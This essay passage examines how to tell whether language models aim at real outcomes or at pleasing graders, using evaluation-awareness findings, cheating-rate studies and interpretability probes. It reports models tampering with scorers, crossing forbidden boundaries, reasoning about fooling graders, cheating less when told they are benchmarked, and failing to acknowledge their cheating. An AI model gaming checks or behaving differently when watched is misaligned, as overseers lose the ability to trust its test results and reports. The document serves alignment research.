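If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its test results reveal little about how it will behave in deployment, even if the belief was well installed. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

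Training a model on documents avoids putting a suspicious statement in the prompt, which could reveal the test. When Højmark and colleagues put a grader's preference in the prompt, some models sided with the users or the leadership because they identified the statement as a trap. A search of the runs with document-trained models found no clear case of a model voicing doubt about its new beliefs, but the coding tasks themselves may still look like tests. The researchers added ten scenarios on topics such as sabotage and shutdown, partly because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. The average gap over the 14 evaluations may therefore be larger than it would be in routine programming. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and doubt that the method will keep working on models that can notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

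### What the result rules out

If a goal has nothing to do with the grader, swapping beliefs about the grader should not move behaviour in the grader's direction. The late checkpoint's 78-point difference is therefore strong evidence against a pure goal of carrying out the leadership's wishes, at least in that task. A result in the other direction would be less informative about the outcome goal, as some predictions for the grader-versus-leadership test show:

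| Goal | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The grader's approval | Sides with the grader |
| A long-term aim that it can protect by scoring well | Sides with the grader |
| Doing what the leadership intends | Sides with the leadership |
| Making the leadership believe that it did | Sides with the leadership |
| Working code in any style | No gap |
| Being deployed | Sides with whichever it thinks decides on deployment |

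A model that sides with the leadership may have an outcome goal, or it may have a measurement goal based on the leadership's opinion instead of the grader's. To tell which, an evaluator would need a case in which the leadership is mistaken about what happened. An evaluator also can't tell from the gap whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to avoid modification, and Højmark and colleagues don't try to.

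The last row comes from Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which argues that wanting to be deployed, or wanting each action reinforced, is about as plausible as wanting reward. Each of these goals needs its own discrepant case, because a test that sets reward against the developer's wishes may miss a model that would give up reward to be deployed.

### Falling rates of cheating

Developers often have simpler evidence, which is how often a model cheats when it has the chance. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the security firm Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The firm counted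 a model as cheating if it tampered with the scorer, crossed a forbidden boundary, or reached a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

These figures compare models at a single point in time, so they don't show a decline on their own. Other evidence from the same year was less encouraging. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) found that agents still often cheat and reason explicitly about fooling the grader.

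High rates of cheating are evidence against an outcome goal, provided that the model understood what its users wanted. Low rates are ambiguous, because a system with a measurement goal also stays honest when it expects cheating to fail or be punished. Suppose that such a system would cheat in each scenario with probability $r$, independently, and that a system with the outcome goal never cheats. A clean record over 25 scenarios then favours the outcome goal by a factor of

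$$\frac{1}{(1-r)^{25}}.$$

For $r=20\%$ this is about 265. If the system expects to be caught and $r$ is only 1%, it is about 1.3, so the same clean record provides almost no evidence. The evaluator can't tell from the record alone which value of $r$ to use.

An experiment can help by changing what the model expects and leaving the task alone. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the author takes a task designed to tempt models into cheating and adds one line to the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The rates for two versions of Anthropic's Claude were:

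| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line in place, the newer version appears to have improved by 46 percentage points, but without it the improvement is only 23 points. The experiment covers one task, and its author calls the findings very tentative. It also doesn't establish what goal Fable 5.2 had. The model may have wanted to look good to the testers, or it may have taken the line as a hint that they didn't want shortcuts. Contrasting the grader with another authority is meant to separate explanations like these.

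On its *Scheming research* page, Apollo Research asks the same general question, whether models with less visible misbehaviour are becoming aligned or just better at doing what they believe the grader rewards. Asking the models is not a reliable way to find out. UK AISI, the institute behind the July test, found that models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have sincerely misunderstood the rules.

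### Reading a model's internal activity

Internal activity is a further source of data, because two systems can behave identically and still compute their answers differently. The non-identifiability proof concerns only the labels, so it doesn't cover this data. Højmark and colleagues cite two findings by Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

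The second finding is more informative about goals because it comes from an intervention. A model with any goal, including an outcome goal, could notice a grader. But if the model's behaviour changes when researchers suppress the representation, it must have been using that representation, though perhaps only to work out what its users wanted.

Access to a network's internals doesn't remove the need for discrepant cases with correct labels, because interpreting the internal activity can bring back the original ambiguity. Suppose a network contains one signal equal to $y$ and another equal to $m$, and the owners train a linear detector to report whether the diamond is safe. If all the training cases have $y=m$, those cases determine only the sum of the weights on the two signals, as in the regression with two identical columns, so the detector could give a fake any score. Some of the probes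 in the measurement-tampering experiments failed in this way and ranked fakes above real successes.

Researchers could use the models with known tendencies to train a detector. It would learn to tell the version of gpt-oss-120b that pleases the grader from the one that pleases the leadership, using tasks where the grader and the leadership disagree. It is unclear whether the detector would recognise a similar goal that arose in ordinary training, because Højmark and colleagues suspect that their brief training instilled surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

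Newer tools produce descriptions instead of scores. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and says such techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. But a translation such as "the diamond is safe" could refer to the diamond or to the picture. To find out which, an evaluator has to check the text the tool produces when the model represents the diamond on the screen as a fake.
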